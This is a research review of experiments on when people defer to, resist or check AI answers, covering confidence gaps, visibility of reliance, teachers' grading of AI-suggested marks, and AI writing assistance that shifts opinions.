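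Other researchers have asked people about their confidence before showing them the AI's answer or letting them hand over the task. Cohen and colleagues did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the experiment mentioned earlier in which more confident people had lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. In that experiment, 27 master's students worked on visual puzzles that asked them to find the missing panel in a pattern, and they rated their confidence in each first answer from 1 to 5.

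The analysis covers 206 cases in which the student and the AI disagreed. Students who had rated their confidence at 1 adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had rated it at 5. Students gave these ratings before they saw the AI's answer, so the answer could not have changed them. The difference is large, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample.

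The students also had good reason to doubt themselves. Only 37% of their first answers were right, and the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. A student who knew both figures and had no strong view about a particular puzzle should usually have switched.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured how confident people were in themselves and in the AI. They recruited 240 people online and simulated the AI with scripted answers that were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them, and then saw the correct answer.

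In a model that included both beliefs, people had about 21% higher odds of handing over the question for each 10 points higher they rated the AI's accuracy, and about 14% lower odds for each 10 points higher they rated themselves. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI are the main driver. But the margins of error are wide enough that people may have given the two beliefs equal weight, as they would if they acted on the difference between the two ratings.

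In *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026), changes in people's view of themselves seem to have affected whether they deferred to an AI more than changes in their view of the AI did. The study asked 240 people in the United States to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as their age and occupation, or to hand the case to an AI that was right 77% of the time. They first rated how capable they and the AI were at the task in general, and then did so again for each of 12 cases. People who rated themselves lower on a case than they had in general were much more likely to hand it over (a coefficient of −3.07 on the log-odds scale). Rating the AI higher on a case than in general had a smaller effect (1.12).

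These changes in belief had far less effect on whether the final answer was right. The corresponding coefficients were −0.36 and 0.16, and the second was not statistically significant. The first was negative, meaning that people did slightly worse on cases where they felt more capable than usual. Their sense of who was better suited to a case largely decided who handled it, but poorly predicted who would get it right. The analysis was exploratory, and people received no feedback that could have corrected their impressions.

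These people did not generally feel inferior to the AI. Across the four groups in the experiment, average ratings ranged from 72% to 80% for their own ability and from 65% to 72% for the AI's. The result may not extend to newer systems, because a programme that sorts people by income is less imposing than a chatbot that writes fluent essays. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume its reviewers feel outmatched just because they work with an AI.

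In both experiments, people decided whether to use the AI before seeing its answer, so the results are better evidence about who will hand work to an AI than about who will overrule it.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment decisions, the 152 people who described themselves as beginners or intermediates moved further towards the AI's advice than the 88 who described themselves as advanced or expert. The less experienced group also reported that the advice had influenced them more. But the more experienced group gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust, which suggests that trust alone does not determine how much people rely on an AI.

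Self-rated experts may also become less willing to accept an AI's advice over time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compared an AI that always gave advice with one that sometimes withheld it. When the AI always gave advice, experts accepted it less as the study went on, even on questions where their own first answer was wrong. Sometimes withholding advice largely prevented this decline, though the effect was only marginally significant. Experts whose AI sometimes withheld advice also gave more correct final answers. Withholding advice had no clear effect on people who did not consider themselves experts.

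### Superiority or human-likeness

Lack and colleagues argue against the idea that people defer to chatbots because the chatbots seem human, rather than because they seem cleverer. Their paper is about chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many language models produce before an answer. It relies on conceptual argument and earlier studies, not new data.

Lack and colleagues accept that human-likeness plays some part. People wouldn't ask a model to weigh evidence or make a judgment unless they thought it could, and text such as "I initially assumed this, but on reflection" makes it look capable. But other people can reason too, and we don't let just anyone calculate a drug dose or interpret a contract for us. We defer to those we think are more competent or better informed. Lack and colleagues conclude that human-likeness is only the "vehicle" for deference, and that perceived superiority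 and authority drive it.

The paper suggests that chatbots are unusual because people credit them with both the precision and objectivity long associated with machines and something like human understanding. It cites an earlier study in which clinicians saw AI explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some responded that "the model must know something I don't". This response clearly describes people discounting evidence because they feel less knowledgeable than the AI, although a few remarks can't show how common that is.

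The argument shows that seeming human is not enough to make people defer, but it could still make a difference. Two equally competent advisers could have different amounts of influence if one were friendlier or sounded more thoughtful, as two equally qualified doctors can. Human-likeness may also be less necessary than the word "vehicle" implies, since Lee and Moray's plant operators handed control to automatic controllers that had nothing human about them.

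Lack and colleagues warn that people take an AI's success at one task as a sign that it will be good at others. Biswas and colleagues observed this directly, which is stronger evidence than Lack and colleagues' own paper provides. People who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, although the tasks were unrelated and the AI's accuracy differed greatly between them. Within a task, people changed their ratings only about half as much as the evidence warranted. A reviewer who has seen an AI write excellent prose could therefore feel less able than the AI at arithmetic too, and might take a long time to notice if that was wrong.

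### Does the feeling cause the deference?

In the studies above, people who doubted themselves or thought highly of an AI relied on it more. That is not enough to show that these beliefs caused the reliance. Most of the researchers measured people's existing confidence without trying to change it, and people with low confidence differ from others in ways that could also make them defer.

The most obvious difference between confident and unconfident people is ability. People who find a task hard tend to be less confident, and they are also less able to spot the AI's mistakes, whatever they think of themselves. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for whether each first answer was right, which helps, but a single answer is a crude measure of ability. The adjustment treats a student who guessed correctly the same as one who worked out the solution, even though the student who guessed has good reason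 to switch to the AI's answer.

Low confidence may also be accurate, in which case it doesn't need fixing. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the chatbot was wrong half the time, but someone who copied every answer would still have got about 50% of the puzzles right, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. Average participants who thought the chatbot was at least as good as they were had therefore judged well. But by deferring to it, they lost the chance to combine its right answers with their own.

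Effort is hard to separate from both feeling less able and deferring to the AI. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people who enjoy hard thinking followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, and payment with feedback raised accuracy whether or not people had a chatbot. Someone who says they are bad at puzzles may be describing their ability, expressing a dislike of puzzles, or making an excuse for not trying.

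Working with an AI can also change how capable people feel. In a second experiment on event planning, Colombatto and colleagues chose at random who would see the AI's plan, and those who saw it gained more confidence in their own ability than those who didn't. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes an experiment that measured self-confidence before, during and after work with an AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which summarises the findings, reports that people's self-confidence came to follow the confidence the AI expressed, and that the change persisted after the AI was gone. A survey that asks reviewers how capable they feel after a month of working with an AI may therefore be measuring the AI's effect on their confidence, and could even find that the people who defer most feel the most capable.

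To isolate the effect of believing you are less able than the AI, researchers need to change that belief at random while keeping the AI's answers the same. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues came close in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025). They asked 121 people to read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether the share price would rise or fall. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and a statement, chosen at random, that the AI was right either 51% or 80% of the time.

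When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its prediction 26.9% of the time if they had read that it was 51% accurate, and 36.3% of the time if they had read that it was 80% accurate. So telling people that an AI is better makes them defer to it more, but the effect is small compared with what the accuracy figures would justify. On a question with two possible answers, an AI that is right 51% of the time is barely better than guessing, so there is little reason to accept its answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, anyone less than 80% sure of their own answer should normally switch.

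The statement had more effect on confident people. The higher figure raised acceptance from 16% to 30% when participants were relatively sure of their first prediction, but only from 40% to 45% when they were less sure. The less confident people may have needed less encouragement because they already had a reason to accept the AI's answer.

Takayanagi and colleagues also report that people with low self-confidence accepted the AI's prediction 42.3% of the time, compared with 23.2% for people with high self-confidence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they did not vary people's self-confidence experimentally and because of how they measured it. Participants gave each prediction on a slider from −100 (a fall) to 100 (a rise), and the distance from zero counted as their confidence. If the AI predicts a fall, someone who starts at 5 and moves 10 points towards it now predicts a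 fall too, while someone who starts at 80 and moves the same distance still predicts a rise. Low confidence would therefore predict switching even if everyone responded to the AI in the same way.

The same problem affects the paper's headline estimate, that shaping people's self-confidence could improve the performance of human-AI teams by nearly 50%. The estimate compares cases in which people already had high or low confidence, and assumes that someone moved from one group to the other would behave like its existing members. The researchers also varied the tone of the summaries at random and found that it was related to people's confidence. But a cheerful summary may also change people's share price predictions, so varying the tone doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

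*Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck on risky decisions, in which just knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to over-rely on it, even when it conflicted with other information they had. People may think an AI is more able than a human adviser, but they may also think it is more objective or less self-interested, so their reliance may not come from feeling less able than the AI.

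Fewer experiments have changed how people see themselves. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), Ma and colleagues first observed how self-confidence relates to reliance and then tried to correct people's self-confidence. Spitzer and Holstein report that showing people how their past confidence compared with their actual accuracy made their later reliance on the AI more appropriate. But accurate feedback makes overconfident people less confident and underconfident people more so, and it also teaches both groups something about the task, so it doesn't isolate the effect of simply feeling less able.

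A better test would give people a practice round, then tell a random half that they had done well and the rest that they had done badly. Everyone would then review the same AI answers, some of them wrong. None of the experiments above did this. If feeling less able than the AI makes people defer, those told they had done badly should have a lower catch rate and a lower false override rate than the others.

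The two rates would also show what kind of deference it was. If d′ stayed the same, people would still be checking as well as before but demanding more evidence before objecting, which may be sensible when an AI really is better. If d′ fell, they would be checking less carefully. Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment supports only the broader claim that people accept more answers from an AI when they believe it is more accurate. It doesn't show whether they also check those answers less.

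## When feeling outmatched leads to resistance or has no effect

Some people who feel outmatched by an AI resist it or work harder, although the research on machine operators predicts that they will overrule it less. A capable AI also doesn't always make people feel outmatched.

### Creative work

Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, showed people a piece of creative work. They told half the participants that a generative AI had made it and the other half that another online survey-taker had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could have done better. The last column of the table gives the difference in confidence between the two groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

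| Work shown | Confidence if "made by AI" | Confidence if "made by a person" | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Factual paragraph | 3.05 | 3.03 | About 0 |

Each comparison involved about 400 people. The poem was by Robert Frost, one of America's best-known poets, but people who thought an AI had written it were more confident that they could outdo it.

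This is probably because people thought AI was bad at creative work. In every creative experiment, they rated the supposed AI author as less able than the supposed human one. They rated the two about equally on the factual paragraph, where the label made no difference to their confidence. In two further experiments with 800 people each, those who read that the author had great emotional depth or authenticity became less confident in themselves, whether the author was an AI or a person.

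This suggests that people don't feel outmatched by every AI. It isn't evidence against the idea that people who do feel outmatched will defer, because people who think little of an AI's jokes don't feel outmatched by it. Reich and Teeny also didn't ask anyone to review anything. Their closest measure of behaviour was whether people accepted an offer to write their own story, which 23.5% did after reading a story labelled as written by an AI and 14.5% did after reading one labelled as written by a human. Every group saw an author label, so the AI label may have raised confidence or the human label may have lowered it.

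People who had seen an "AI" caption were more confident in their own captions, rating them funnier than the other group rated theirs, but three independent raters found no difference between the two groups' captions. A reviewer whose confidence rises for this reason would object more often without being any better at spotting mistakes.

People may also come to feel outmatched at creative work as AI improves. In another experiment, a funny caption lowered people's confidence by 0.85 standard deviations compared with a dull one, while the label changed it by only 0.24 standard deviations.

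### Denying that the AI is competent

*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies of the belief that humans and AI are rivals, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. This belief made people more averse to AI because they saw it as a greater threat to human identity. They responded by denying that the AI was competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when the AI was superior or when the task was one that humans and AI share, and weaker when the task was dangerous.

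The most direct support for the prediction that feeling outmatched makes people defensive appears to have been published only as a conference poster abstract. The abstract gives no sample sizes, effect sizes or task descriptions, so readers cannot tell whether anyone rejected an AI's answer or only expressed a dislike of AI.

In *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness to Collaborate* (2025), Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues asked 797 people to imagine finishing a poker tournament in which they had done as well as or worse than an AI or a human opponent. Those who imagined losing to the AI trusted it less and were less willing to work with it on an unrelated task. One of the researchers adds in *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), a blog post from the German research institute HIIG, that these participants also rated the AI as less competent, even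 though it had beaten them in the scenario.

The choice of poker may explain part of this, because winning at poker involves bluffing and people could reasonably have doubted the winner's honesty. That wouldn't explain why they also doubted its competence. Participants also only imagined the game, and overall they still preferred working with an AI to working with a person.

Whether people asked for an AI's help may also affect whether they resist it. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) compared help given before people asked for it with help given on request. Unrequested help made people feel more threatened (an average rating of 2.76, against 2.10), and those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept it. The difference in threat was larger when the helper was human. Reviewers usually see an AI's answer whether or not they want it, so they could react the same way,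 but the experiment did not vary the helper's ability.

Many people who reject an AI's answers do so because they think they know better, not because they feel defensive. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, people who believed they outperformed the AI departed further from its scores (a correlation of 0.34). When a reviewer often overrules an AI, an organisation can't tell from the overrides alone whether the reviewer feels threatened by the AI or unimpressed by it.

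### Trying harder after losing

Feeling outmatched could also affect how well people work, which would matter for review even if they were just as willing to object. The psychologists Nicolas Spatola and Alice Normand tested this by making students believe they were competing with a computer. Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes the experiment, in which about 75 students had to complete visual patterns from an intelligence test. Their supposed competitor, an "artificial agent", was a recording of a pulsating blob in the corner of the screen.

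After 24 questions, some students saw made-up scores showing that the agent had beaten them, some saw made-up scores showing that they had beaten it, and the rest saw no scores. In the next round, the students who thought they were losing reached correct answers faster than the other two groups, but they did not get more questions right. This gain in speed depended on students not feeling threatened by the agent or uncomfortable with it.

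A similar experiment with a robot had the opposite result. In *Who's Better?* (2025), Yaar and Erel had 66 students count symbols on cubes while a robotic dog did a similar search beside them. A hidden researcher controlled the dog so that it finished before, after or at the same time as the student. Students who lost to the dog reported lower self-esteem than either of the other groups. They also counted less accurately than students who beat it, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of students who tied with it.

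The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. Spatola and Normand's students had a second round to catch up, while Yaar and Erel's had to keep working as the robot pulled ahead. In interviews, 18 students who had lost to the robot talked about their feelings, and 14 of them described mostly negative ones, such as stress and frustration. This fits the finding that threat removes the benefit, but neither experiment varied threat separately from losing.

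Participants in both experiments never reviewed the AI's work, so the results provide little evidence about deference. Someone who works faster after losing to an AI may still accept its answers, and someone who becomes discouraged may accept them because they lack the energy to check.

### Being seen to follow the AI

People sometimes reject an AI's advice because of how taking it would look. David Almog, an economist at Northwestern University, tested this with real decisions in two experiments where people sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "clock". They answered first, then saw the answer of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time. If the answers differed, they could switch to the AI's.

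The first experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) had 220 participants. Everyone had a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with other people's. When the AI disagreed with them, participants who knew this switched to its answer 72% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%, even though nobody would penalise them for using the AI and they might never speak to the caller again. The effect came mainly from participants who were not white, but that analysis was exploratory and the groups were small.

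For the second experiment, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through Upwork and offered some of them a second job at double the pay. A recruitment specialist's ratings influenced who got it. For some workers, the specialist saw only their accuracy; for others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
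|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Right in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers knew that the specialist had instructions to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so switching less was a poor strategy unless they expected the specialist to ignore those instructions. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track records made no difference.

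Workers in Almog's study seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose a strength for the company to mention in its public feedback. When they expected the feedback to reveal how much they had relied on the AI, 26% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 12% otherwise. The worry had some basis, because when returning workers rated one another, they marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. The raters' own pay depended on choosing an accurate partner.

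Every worker was less accurate than the AI when working alone, so they were outmatched on average whether or not they felt it. Almog did not measure how they rated their own ability against the AI's. The experiments show that people can accept less advice from a better AI for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about its ability.

### Defensive overruling and careful checking

An organisation that worries about deference should judge a rise in overrides by which answers people reject. Careful checking means looking for evidence that a particular answer is wrong, so it should raise the catch rate without raising the false override rate. Defensive overruling means rejecting answers to protect one's self-image or reputation. The wish to look independent is just as strong when the AI is right, so both rates rise.

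Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 90% of them right, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors and overrules 5% of its right answers. If the reviewer becomes defensive and also rejects one in ten of the answers they would have accepted, regardless of the evidence, they catch 46% of the errors and overrule 14.5% of the right answers. That is 6 more errors caught and about 86 more right answers rejected. If the reviewer instead checks more carefully and catches 60% of the errors, while still overruling 5% of the right answers, they catch 20 more errors than before. In signal detection terms, the defensive reviewer has mostly lowered their threshold for overruling the AI, while the careful reviewer has a higher d′, meaning they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's participants became more careful in this sense when they received payment and feedback.

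Almog's freelancers became more defensive when their reliance on the AI was visible. Per 100 images, they rejected the AI's answer about 4.3 more times than the other group and finished with 2.7 fewer right answers. Overruling a right answer always loses one correct answer, while overruling a wrong answer gains at most one. So if both groups initially disagreed with the AI equally often, between 2.7 and 3.5 of the 4.3 extra overrides must have rejected a right answer. The false override rate would then have risen by 3 to 4 percentage points and the catch rate by 5 to 11.

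The higher catch rate did not make up for the extra false overrides. It rose by more than the false override rate only because the AI made few mistakes. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, accuracy improves only if the catch rate rises at least 5.7 times as much as the false override rate, and here it rose at most 3.4 times as much. Almog also simulated workers with hidden reliance overruling the AI more often at random. In the simulation, their gain from the AI's advice fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that workers with visible reliance gained.

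Even poorly chosen overrides can be worthwhile if missed errors are much more harmful than false overrides. If rejecting an answer sent it for a second check, these overrides would have been worthwhile once a missed error was about 4.4 times as harmful as a false override, and possibly at a lower ratio. But an organisation in that position would do better to openly ask reviewers to object more readily than to rely on their pride.

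There is little sign in Almog's results that defensive reviewers check the AI more carefully, though wanting to prove it wrong could give them a reason to look for its mistakes. Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not significantly more accurate, and the workers spent no longer deciding whether to switch.

### What separates the outcomes

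Three conditions could explain why people sometimes defer to an AI and sometimes resist it. Experiments have tested some of these conditions much more than others.

| Condition | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whether other people can see the reliance | Visible reliance reduced switching and accuracy in both of Almog's experiments | That it has more effect on people who feel outmatched |
| Whether people see the AI's lead as real | A higher stated accuracy increased acceptance; imagining a loss to an AI reduced trust in it | That people defer when they accept the lead and resist when they deny it |
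| Whether the task matters to the person's identity | No experiment here varied this and then measured overruling | That people resist more on tasks central to who they are |

Visibility has the best evidence, but its effect depends on what the observer sees and values. Almog's comparison groups also had observers, but those observers saw only the groups' results. In a workplace where managers criticise people for overruling the AI, making decisions visible might well increase deference. Radiologists who expect patients to blame them for ordering fewer tests than the AI recommends already face similar pressure.

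Findings about how people respond to an AI's superior performance appear to conflict. Takayanagi and colleagues found that people accepted more of an AI's predictions when they read that it was more accurate, while Asbach and colleagues found that people trusted an AI less after it beat them at poker. One possible explanation is that people treat an accuracy figure as information about how useful the AI is, but see a loss as a reflection on themselves. If so, reviewers would tend to defer when told that an AI is right 95% of the time, but might become defensive when told that it beats them. Nobody has compared the two messages while keeping the AI's answers the same.

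Identity is the most intuitive of the three conditions and has the weakest support. Reich and Teeny's creative tasks are arguably closer to most people's sense of themselves than a paragraph about rain, but differences in how good people thought the AI was could explain their results without identity. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption* surveyed psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service and found that feeling AI threatened their professional identity predicted a weaker intention to use it. However, after adjusting for social influence and for how useful and easy to use staff found AI, the threat explained only an additional 0.4% or so of the variation in that intention. This may understate its importance. If threatened people protect themselves by denying that the AI is any good, as Wang reports, they will also rate it as less useful, and adjusting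 for usefulness would hide much of the effect.

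## Checking AI writing and AI grading

Most experiments so far used questions with a single right answer, so researchers could count how many of the AI's mistakes people overruled. But much of the AI output people now check is text, such as reports, plans and feedback on essays. A reviewer can keep one paragraph, reword the next and delete a third, and competent reviewers may reasonably disagree about each decision. The worst fault may also be an omission, which leaves no passage for the reviewer to object to.

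Well-written text can also make its author seem more able. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their views on political questions. An AI then wrote another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative and their writers 8 points more confident. They also judged those writers to be much better educated (an odds ratio of 5.3). This effect may be weaker when reviewers know that an AI wrote the text.

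The writers also reviewed the AI's paragraphs. They edited them only 23% of the time, mostly lightly, and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. Even when the AI was told only how strongly the writer agreed with a proposition and had to supply the reasons itself, writers edited fewer than 30% of its paragraphs.

These writers may have felt that the AI was better at expressing their opinions, and accepted changes to the substance along with the better wording. They are unlikely to have felt less knowledgeable about the opinions themselves, since people know their own opinions better than any AI does. The AI's paragraphs made them seem more politically extreme, which most of them said they didn't want.

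In a follow-up with 669 writers, some saw a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited no more than the others did. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the problem is unlikely to explain why people accept the text. But a general warning doesn't show which sentence goes too far, so writers may have believed it and still not known what to change.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

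Grading also involves judging written work, but researchers can design an exercise with a correct grade. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of its five parts as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct parts, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw one correct part, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told about half the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had suggested the grade, and the rest that an AI had.

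The main measure was how far the teacher's own grade was from the fair one, not the share of teachers who changed the suggested grade. Every suggested grade was wrong by 3 points, so the average distance also shows how much of the error teachers corrected.

| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade | Share of the error corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh, from a colleague | 1.384 | 54% |
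| Too harsh, from an AI | 1.584 | 47% |
| Too lenient, from a colleague | 1.930 | 36% |
| Too lenient, from an AI | 1.813 | 40% |

Teachers corrected less of a harsh grading error when they thought an AI had made it. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

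The label made no significant difference to lenient grades, but the estimate is imprecise (95% interval from −0.63 to 0.41 points). On its own, it is consistent with an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. In a combined analysis, however, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

The suggested grade affected teachers' marking more than the label saying who had set it. Even when teachers thought a colleague had set the grade, and could work out the right answer from the list, they left almost half of the harsh error and nearly two-thirds of the lenient one uncorrected. The news site Silicon Canals suggests that they corrected less of the lenient error because teachers tend to mark upwards, which brings them closer to the fair grade when the suggestion is too harsh and further from it when it is too lenient.

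The AI label affected harsh grades most among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who rated their technological literacy highly (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). The effect was small and not statistically significant among science and mathematics teachers, and among those who were older, less qualified or less confident with technology. The margins of error for some of these groups overlap, so the groups may not differ.

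### Belief in the AI or doubt about oneself

Teachers' beliefs about the AI explain the grading results better than doubts about their own ability do. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so teachers in both groups should have been equally sure of their own ability. Teachers who doubted themselves would also have had reason to accept a colleague's grade, or a lenient one. And highly qualified teachers who are confident with technology have no obvious reason to think they are bad at counting correct answers.

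But after grading, the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether its suggestion was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes this to people taking strictness as a sign of competence and not giving a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt.

Goulas and colleagues also report that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. They take this to mean that the AI label made the grader seem more competent, which is hard to reconcile with teachers' lower ratings of the AI. The timing of the ratings is also a problem. Silicon Canals points out that teachers who had just let a grade stand had a reason to rate the grader well.

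Teachers' reluctance to overrule the AI in only one direction also looks more like fear of blame than feeling inferior, since a teacher who raises a strict grade might worry about looking soft. However, the survey was anonymous and no real student's grade depended on it. The researchers didn't ask teachers to compare their own ability with the AI's, so the experiment can't measure the confidence gap directly.

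Every suggested grade was wrong, so the experiment can't show how the label affects the false override rate either. In *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, the AI's grades for short answers generally matched human instructors' grades, with tiny average differences. If an AI is also that accurate on individual grades, teachers who rarely change them will usually be right. Their reluctance would hurt the few students whom the AI had marked too harshly.

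### Keeping the AI's draft

People reviewing an AI's plan can keep as much of it as they like. In the event-planning experiments described earlier, Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by the cosine similarity between the AI's plan and the one each person submitted. Here, the score runs from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for matching ones. In the first experiment, 53% of submitted plans scored above 0.8 when people had asked for the AI's plan, compared with 5% when they hadn't.

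Among people who had asked the AI for a draft, the similarity between their submitted plan and the AI's was 0.03 lower for each standard deviation of confidence in their own planning and 0.02 higher for each standard deviation of confidence in the AI. The confidence gap predicts both differences, but they were small. Confidence seems to have made more difference to whether people asked for a draft than to what they did with it. These are only correlations, since the researchers didn't vary people's confidence.

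Someone who checks a good plan carefully and keeps it gets the same similarity score as someone who copies it unread. The researchers also offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan, which gave people a good reason to keep a long, detailed one.

The steps that the researchers secretly removed from the AI's plans are a better test of how well people checked them. In the second, randomised experiment, they removed three steps from each plan. People who saw the AI's plan included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people who worked without it, so seeing the plan made people less likely to think of what it left out. Those who saw it still wrote more complete plans overall, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5%, because it helped them with the steps it included.

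Unlike in the first experiment, people who were more confident in themselves included more of the missing steps, whether or not they had seen the AI's plan. They also wrote more complete plans in general, so they may simply have been better planners. Confidence in the AI again made no difference.

### What workers report about their own checking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked each person to describe three tasks they had used it for, and kept 936 of these examples. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of them. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

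Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Each extra point of self-confidence was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output with about 36% higher odds. General trust in AI was unrelated to critical thinking once the analysis included these ratings, so how people felt about the AI on a particular task seems to have mattered more than their overall attitude.

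Some participants described something close to feeling inferior to the AI. They doubted their ability to check grammar or write a legal letter, so they accepted the AI's text by default. Others could tell that a text was poor but didn't know how to fix it. Colleagues had criticized a document that one participant wrote with ChatGPT, and the participant was unsure how to improve it. Of the 319 participants, 72 mentioned difficulty improving the AI's output and 58 mentioned difficulty inspecting it. A reviewer may therefore be willing to object to a text but leave it alone because they have nothing better to replace it with.

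Other reasons for not checking had little to do with ability. Forty-four participants said they lacked time, and 11 thought critical thinking wasn't part of their job. One of the 11 wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left the checking to another part of the team. An organisation that asks several people to check the same text might get less checking than it expects if each of them assumes someone else will do it.

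These results depend on people describing their own thinking accurately. Someone may not notice they have stopped checking, or may remember checking a text and conclude they must have felt confident. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have confused less effort with less critical thinking. The survey didn't measure the quality of the AI's output, so it can't show whether people who reported thinking critically caught more errors.

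### Comparing one's own advice with the AI's

Seeing an AI's work first could change what reviewers think of their own. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, asked 364 people to write advice for a friend who found it hard to be authentic when dating. Some wrote their advice before reading ChatGPT's advice on the same problem, and others read ChatGPT's first. Everyone rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

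People who read ChatGPT's advice before writing their own rated their own as less authentic than people who wrote first did (6.18 compared with 6.45). They didn't rate it as lower in quality or less effective, as they might have if the AI had made them feel less able. People who wrote first rated ChatGPT's advice as higher in quality (5.74 compared with 5.46). Osborne and Bailey suggest that the effort of writing advice reduced people's bias against the AI's. The evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.035, in one of six comparisons), although they report that they replicated the main effects with a different topic. If they are right, asking reviewers to answer first could make them think more highly of the AI's answer.

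In another experiment, Osborne and Bailey told 380 people that ChatGPT's advice came from another online worker. The order no longer made a significant difference, and people rated the advice higher in quality than their own (6.01 against 5.34). In the first group, who knew the advice was ChatGPT's, the two ratings were about equal (5.60 and 5.47). As in Reich and Teeny's creative tasks, people seemed more likely to feel outmatched by a stranger than by an AI. But Osborne and Bailey measured opinions of the advice and didn't ask anyone to choose between the two versions.

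### Slanted suggestions

The teachers and advice-givers could compare a finished piece of AI work with their own view. Autocomplete makes this harder, because people see its suggestions while still working out what they think. In an experiment led by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. They were also significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

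*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. Both people's writing and the attitudes they reported in a survey afterwards moved towards the AI's position. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift in attitudes at roughly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that most people did not recognise the bias.

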